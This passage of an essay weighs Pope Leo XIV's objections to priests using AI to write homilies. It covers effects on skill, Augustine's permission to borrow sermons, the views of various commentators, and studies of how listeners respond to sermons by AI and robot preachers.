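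Claim (a) is reasonable to expect in Carl's case, because he has stopped drafting, and mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones. But he has written about 720 homilies and would probably keep most of his skill, and the studies of experienced doctors disagree about whether AI causes any loss at all. How much editing protects a writer's ability to compose is unknown. Claim (b) doesn't apply, because he learned to write homilies long ago. Claim (c), a decline in his general ability to think, is unlikely, because he has dropped four hours a week of one kind of thinking from a job that demands several other kinds. On claim (d), there is no reason to expect a meaningful change in his brain.

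### The rest of the week

Carl also has other chances to practise. Many priests preach at weekday Masses, weddings and funerals as well as on Sundays, and the Congregation for Divine Worship gives advice on all of these. If Carl speaks for three minutes without AI every weekday morning, he has to choose and organise a message five times a week. These talks are too short to replace a Sunday homily, but they exercise most of the same abilities. A Protestant pastor who preaches once a week and has AI write the sermon doesn't get this extra practice, and neither would Carl if he used AI on weekdays too.

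His other work overlaps less with homilies. When he teaches a Bible class, he has to read closely and explain the text, and people can interrupt, so he finds out at once if he has been unclear. Through counselling, he learns what his parishioners worry about, which Francis considers essential to preaching, but he gets no practice at composing a talk. Private study keeps up his knowledge, but he can read theology for years without having to reduce a book to one point that a tired listener will remember.

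Carl also saves 192 hours a year, or nearly five working weeks. One hope at the Seton Hall workshop was that AI would free ministers for relationships and the sacraments. In a national survey by Catholic University, 94 per cent of priests named youth ministry, marriage preparation and evangelisation among the Church's priorities in the United States. If Carl spends the saved time with engaged couples and teenagers, he may come to understand his congregation better than Adam does, even as his homily writing gets worse.

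A priest may not get to choose how he uses the time he saves on his homily, though. According to Barna, events, staff, volunteers and administration take up most of pastors' time, even though pastors find preaching and teaching more meaningful. The saved time could easily go to the same work. If he wants to keep his skill, he would do better to use AI for the newsletter and the rota, and spend the time that saves on the homily. About a third of the pastors in Barna's survey already use AI for tasks such as scheduling and email.

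### The seminarian

A seminarian who has AI draft his practice homilies is in a worse position than Carl, because he has no existing skill to rely on. The trials with learners support this claim, (b), better than any study supports the other three claims.

He also has few chances to catch up before his first parish. Only bishops, priests and deacons may give a homily, so until he is a deacon he practises mainly in front of teachers and classmates. If AI drafts all 20 of the homilies he prepares in training (another invented figure), he will arrive in a parish without ever having written one himself.

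Editing a draft is a different task for a seminarian than for Carl. An experienced preacher can see that a story will fall flat in his parish, or that a draft makes three points when one would do, partly because he has made those mistakes himself. A beginner is less able to judge the draft, and if it reads smoothly, he has little reason to suspect a problem. So a habit that makes Carl somewhat less fluent could keep a seminarian from developing the judgment that editing requires.

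But beginners also learn from good examples, and the Vatican's Congregation for Divine Worship recommends the preaching of the Church Fathers, the leading Christian teachers of the early centuries. In Lira and colleagues' experiments, people who saw how AI had improved a letter went on to write better letters. A seminarian could write his own homily, ask AI for another on the same readings, and work out with his teacher which is better and why. This might teach him more than writing alone, though that is only a guess.

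Younger clergy seem keener on AI. In Lifeway Research's survey, 40 per cent of pastors under 45 were experimenting with it, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. If Catholic priests are similar, those most likely to try AI have also had the least time to learn to write homilies without it. Seminaries can check whether students are able to do so by having them write a homily in class with only a Bible and a pen, but a bishop would find it much harder to ask that of a 60-year-old priest.

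## Does the objection to AI homilies depend on the muscle argument?

The objection does not depend on the muscle argument. The Pope's other reason, that a homily shares the priest's faith, would hold even if using AI sharpened a priest's mind. But the faith argument also has a gap, which is easiest to see in the old practice of preaching other people's sermons.

### What it means to share the faith

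In his answer to Fr Pavanello, Leo XIV said that parishioners want to see the priest's faith and his experience of having "known and loved Jesus Christ and his Gospel". A priest has to keep cultivating this, mainly through prayer. Leo meant taking time to listen to Scripture and to tell God about one's difficulties, rather than rushing through the daily prayers of the breviary.

Leo added that a priest who prays like this can offer "something that is not ours". He contrasted such a priest with people on TikTok who believe their followers come for who they are. So a homily should show the priest's own faith, but its message doesn't have to be original, because he received it.

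His argument is short:

1. A true homily shares the preacher's faith.
2. AI has no faith to share.
3. So a homily that AI wrote is not a true homily.

The conclusion follows only if Leo also assumes that a priest can't share his own faith in words a machine composed. That may often be true, but it isn't obvious. A priest can use a Greek dictionary to prepare a homily though the dictionary has no faith, and he is still the one who preaches at Mass if a chatbot writes the text. Step 2 may not matter much, because even if a chatbot had faith, parishioners would be hearing about its faith instead of their priest's.

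### How the two reasons differ

The muscle argument depends on a prediction about what will happen to a priest over time, so data could refute it. Refuting it would not affect the claim that a homily is an act of sharing faith. Catholics would defend that claim from Scripture and tradition, and people outside the Church may see no reason to accept it.

A priest who has lost his faith but writes every homily himself gets all the exercise Leo recommended, but his homilies still fail by the faith argument. Another priest might write a homily every week for practice and then preach ChatGPT's version because it was better. He would keep his skill but ignore what Leo called the most important part. The faith argument also applies to a single AI homily, which could hardly damage anyone's skill.

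The muscle argument has the advantage of appealing to people who don't share Leo's religion. Dicks, a harsh critic of the Church, agrees with Leo in the blog post *The Pope is right. I don't say that very often* because he thinks expressing yourself through AI makes you "a little more stupid every day". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

### Preaching another person's words

The North African bishop Augustine gave the classic permission to borrow sermons in *De doctrina christiana*, a guide to interpreting and teaching Scripture that he finished in the 420s. He writes that some men can deliver a sermon well but can't compose one. If they memorise and preach what someone else has written wisely and eloquently, nobody can blame them, provided they do so "without deception". He even sees an advantage, since preachers who all rely on one real teacher won't contradict each other.

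Augustine considers the objection that this is theft, because in Jeremiah God denounces those who steal his words from their neighbours. He answers that God's word belongs to everyone who obeys it, and that the real thief is the man who preaches well but lives badly.

Clergy have long used homilies written by others. In the late eighth century Paul the Deacon compiled a collection of homilies for Charlemagne, mostly by the Church Fathers, and medieval clergy read aloud and borrowed from such books. Martin Luther published sermons for every Sunday of the year for local pastors in Saxony to preach, as the Lutheran writer Gene Veith notes in Patheos' *The Ethical Problems with AI Sermons* (2025). Priests today can find ready-made homilies online.

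One argument for letting a priest borrow from a person but not from a machine is that the person had faith. A preacher who tried ChatGPT wrote in The Christian Century that its sermon "came from everywhere and nowhere simultaneously", and wondered what kinds of communities and people the sermons it drew on had formed. Writing in The Lamp, Fr Jim Morin, who teaches at a seminary in Nebraska, suggests that using other people's work can bring a priest into a kind of remote communion with them.

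Augustine doesn't require the author of a sermon to be faithful. He says a wicked man who is eloquent may compose a sermon for a good man who isn't, and the good man then "receives from another what really belongs to himself". If a wicked man can write an acceptable sermon, a chatbot's lack of faith can't be enough to disqualify a sermon it writes. A critic could reply that the wicked man understands what he is writing about, but Augustine's argument depends on whether the words are true and how the preacher lives.

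A better answer is that the preacher has to make the words his own. Augustine thinks that believers who couldn't have composed a sermon do this by "composing their lives in harmony with it". Morin says that a priest has to pray over and digest what he finds in a commentary, so the homily still comes from his heart, whereas AI produces the homily itself. That distinguishes a chatbot from a commentary, but not from a website of complete homilies, which Morin also lists among the tools good priests use. And a priest can pray over an AI draft for an hour and cut whatever he doesn't believe. Morin allows that a priest could perhaps use AI as he uses other sources, but doubts that this would happen in practice. The requirement therefore counts against preaching any text unexamined, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

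For most parish priests, the strongest answer is probably that Augustine was excusing men who couldn't compose a sermon. A priest with years of training can compose one even if he is short of time on Saturday, but a priest who has just moved abroad and has to preach in a language he barely speaks may not be able to. A seminarian who has AI write all his practice homilies may also end up unable to compose one, and would then seem to qualify for Augustine's permission. Augustine presumably didn't mean to excuse people who had made themselves incapable. The muscle argument is still useful because it gives a priest a reason not to let himself lose the ability.

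AI homilies may also deceive parishioners. Veith has attended services where the pastor announced that he would preach a sermon by Luther, and he sees no problem with that because it is rather like having a guest preacher. He thinks announcing an AI sermon wouldn't help, because then no pastor would be doing any of the preaching. Augustine would probably disagree, since he counts the man who memorises and delivers a sermon as a preacher. But few priests would enjoy announcing an AI homily, and their reluctance would suggest they know parishioners expect something else.

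A priest who reads his homilies from a book misses the practice of composing them, just as one who uses AI does. If the muscle argument is a good reason to avoid AI, it is also a good reason to avoid such books, which Christians accepted for centuries. This doesn't refute Leo, because something can be permissible and still bad for the person who does it. AI may also do more harm in practice, because a chatbot can add a reference to last week's flood in seconds, while a priest with a printed homily has to adapt it himself. But that is a difference of degree, and anyone who thinks AI homilies are wrong in a way that borrowed ones aren't has to rely on the faith argument.

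### What commentators have said

In *Priests*, an article for the Jesuit magazine *America*, the Chicago priest Louis Cameli (2026) discusses only the faith argument, which he considers correct but in need of development. He doesn't doubt that AI can write well. He once asked ChatGPT what he had written about synodality (roughly, the idea that the whole Church should listen and discern together), and it summarised his work more accurately than he thought he could have done himself.

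Cameli argues that in preaching, one believer shares a person, Jesus Christ, with another. He cites a Dominican motto about handing on to others what one has contemplated. He also calls preaching an act of intimacy, though a public one, because the priest reveals his inner life. He thinks AI can't sustain that combination of intimacy and public speech, and he extends the point to parents, teachers and catechists.

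Cameli thinks parishioners know, at least intuitively, whether a priest believes what he says. They may be worse at telling who wrote a homily. Crary (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the congregation of Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in East Hampton, New York, couldn't say who had written one of his sermons until he told them it was ChatGPT. That is only one congregation, and recognising an author is a different task from recognising sincerity.

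Bhutani (2026) interviewed people on both sides. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told her that people who use AI to draft anything spoken in worship misunderstand what Christians believe is happening in a homily. Churches may be among the last places where people sit in silence and encounter another person directly. Sullivan said Luther would be "rolling over in his grave" at the idea of a software middleman. Luther might have hated the software, but he wrote a year's worth of sermons for other pastors to preach, so he can't have objected to every middleman.

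Darrell Stetler II, a Methodist pastor in Oklahoma City, defends AI on the grounds that he spends the time it saves with people, for example at a hospital bedside. A sermon used to take him 10 to 15 hours, and chatbots save him several of those. He also accepts much of the faith argument. He told Bhutani that AI "cannot love" what it finds and that nothing goes into a sermon until he has gone through it himself, which is close to Augustine's requirement. Veith had already objected to the time-saving defence in 2025, arguing that a sermon is itself pastoral care and asking whether those who make this defence would also let a chatbot counsel people. Stetler could fairly reply that he still preaches the sermon. But he worries about what he could get away with using the tool if he were lazier, and he advises other pastors to use it lightly.

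Some of the disagreement is about whether AI can help a preacher address particular people. Jerusha Neal, who teaches preaching at Duke Divinity School, says in Salon's *Holy ghostwriter* (2025) that a text generator can never truly know a congregation, and so can't offer it a sermon as an act of love. One contributor to an article from PC(USA), an American Presbyterian denomination, suggests telling ChatGPT who will be listening, such as someone going through a divorce, and asking how the sermon might apply to each of them, but she warns preachers not to let it write the whole sermon. These views are compatible, because the preacher has to know his parishioners before he can describe them. A Catholic priest would also have to leave out anything he had heard in confession.

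Other defenders want AI to provoke the preacher's own thinking. Working Preacher's *Preaching and AI* recommends asking a chatbot for the most generic sermon on a passage and then subverting it. Rabbi Bogard told NPR and Religion News Service that he understands a text better after arguing with AI about it, as he would with a study partner. But he added that the real purpose of studying in pairs is to understand your partner, yourself and what it means to be human.

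*Catholic News* (Fully Catholic, 2026) reproduces a Catholic news report in which all the priests consulted concluded that AI can be useful but "can never replace grace". The head of a leading Catholic AI company told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". He and Leo could both be right, since a chatbot might explain Catholic teaching to millions of people and still be unable to give a homily.

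### How listeners respond

Part of the faith argument can be tested, because Leo said that people want to see their priest's faith. The main experiments are in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023). They measured listeners' reactions, not preachers' abilities, so they don't bear on the muscle argument.

The researchers began at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. They paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each for completing a survey and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68 per cent gave something, compared with 80 per cent of those who had heard a human preacher. But the sermons were different and visitors weren't assigned to them at random. Mindar's listeners were also less likely to believe in God, although adjusting for this didn't remove the difference in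 donations.

At a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned either a robot or a human to preach the same sermon each day. Among the 239 visitors they surveyed, those who heard the robot donated roughly a quarter less than those who heard the human. This is better evidence, but the study lasted only two weeks, so chance differences between days could have affected the result.

The third experiment is closest to the question of AI homilies because it involved no robot. Jackson and colleagues had 274 Christians read the same sermon online. Some were told that a preacher had written it and others that AI had. Jackson had written it himself. On ten-point scales, people rated the supposed AI author's credibility at 4.40 and the supposed preacher's at 7.55. They then imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship. Those who believed a human had written it expected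 to feel more committed to their church and faith (6.41, compared with 5.41 for those who believed AI had), an effect size of about 0.4.

Since the words were identical, the gap must come from what people believed about the author. That supports Leo's claim that listeners care who is speaking to them. The credibility scores are less informative than they look, because one of the three questions was whether the author believed the sermon's message, and most people would say that AI doesn't believe anything. A priest could also avoid the effect by not telling anyone he used AI, though he would then have to consider Augustine's condition about deception.

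These results may exaggerate how strongly parishioners would react to a priest who uses ChatGPT. Jackson and colleagues think religious leaders earn trust through sacrifices that would make little sense if they didn't believe, such as celibacy. A robot can't make such sacrifices, but a priest who gets help with his homily is still celibate and visits the sick. Augustine, too, thought a preacher's life mattered more than who wrote his sermon.

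Research since then is mostly less rigorous. Simmerlein (2024), in *Sacred Meets Synthetic*, surveyed people who attended a large AI-generated Protestant service in Germany in 2023. Most responses were sceptical, and some complained that the service lacked personality and emotion, but some people reported spiritual experiences. The study had no ordinary service for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction was due to AI.

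How much of the text AI wrote may also matter. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), an experiment that didn't involve preaching, researchers told people what share of a text was AI's work. Some readers didn't mind a modest share because they felt the human author was still in control. One said AI seemed to have handled the technical side and the human the emotional side. Parishioners might also not mind if a priest used AI to check a date, but a few readers' comments can't show how common that attitude is.

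Surveys suggest that American Christians are divided. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that 72 per cent of practising Christians worry about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, yet 48 per cent would trust it with their spiritual growth. Christian Daily's *A third of US Christians believe AI is better or equal* reports another survey, in which about a third thought AI could develop Bible-based sermons at least as well as people can, while 86 per cent preferred a human for spiritual counselling. If congregations come to accept AI sermons, Leo will have been wrong about what people want to see, but he could still maintain that these aren't true homilies.
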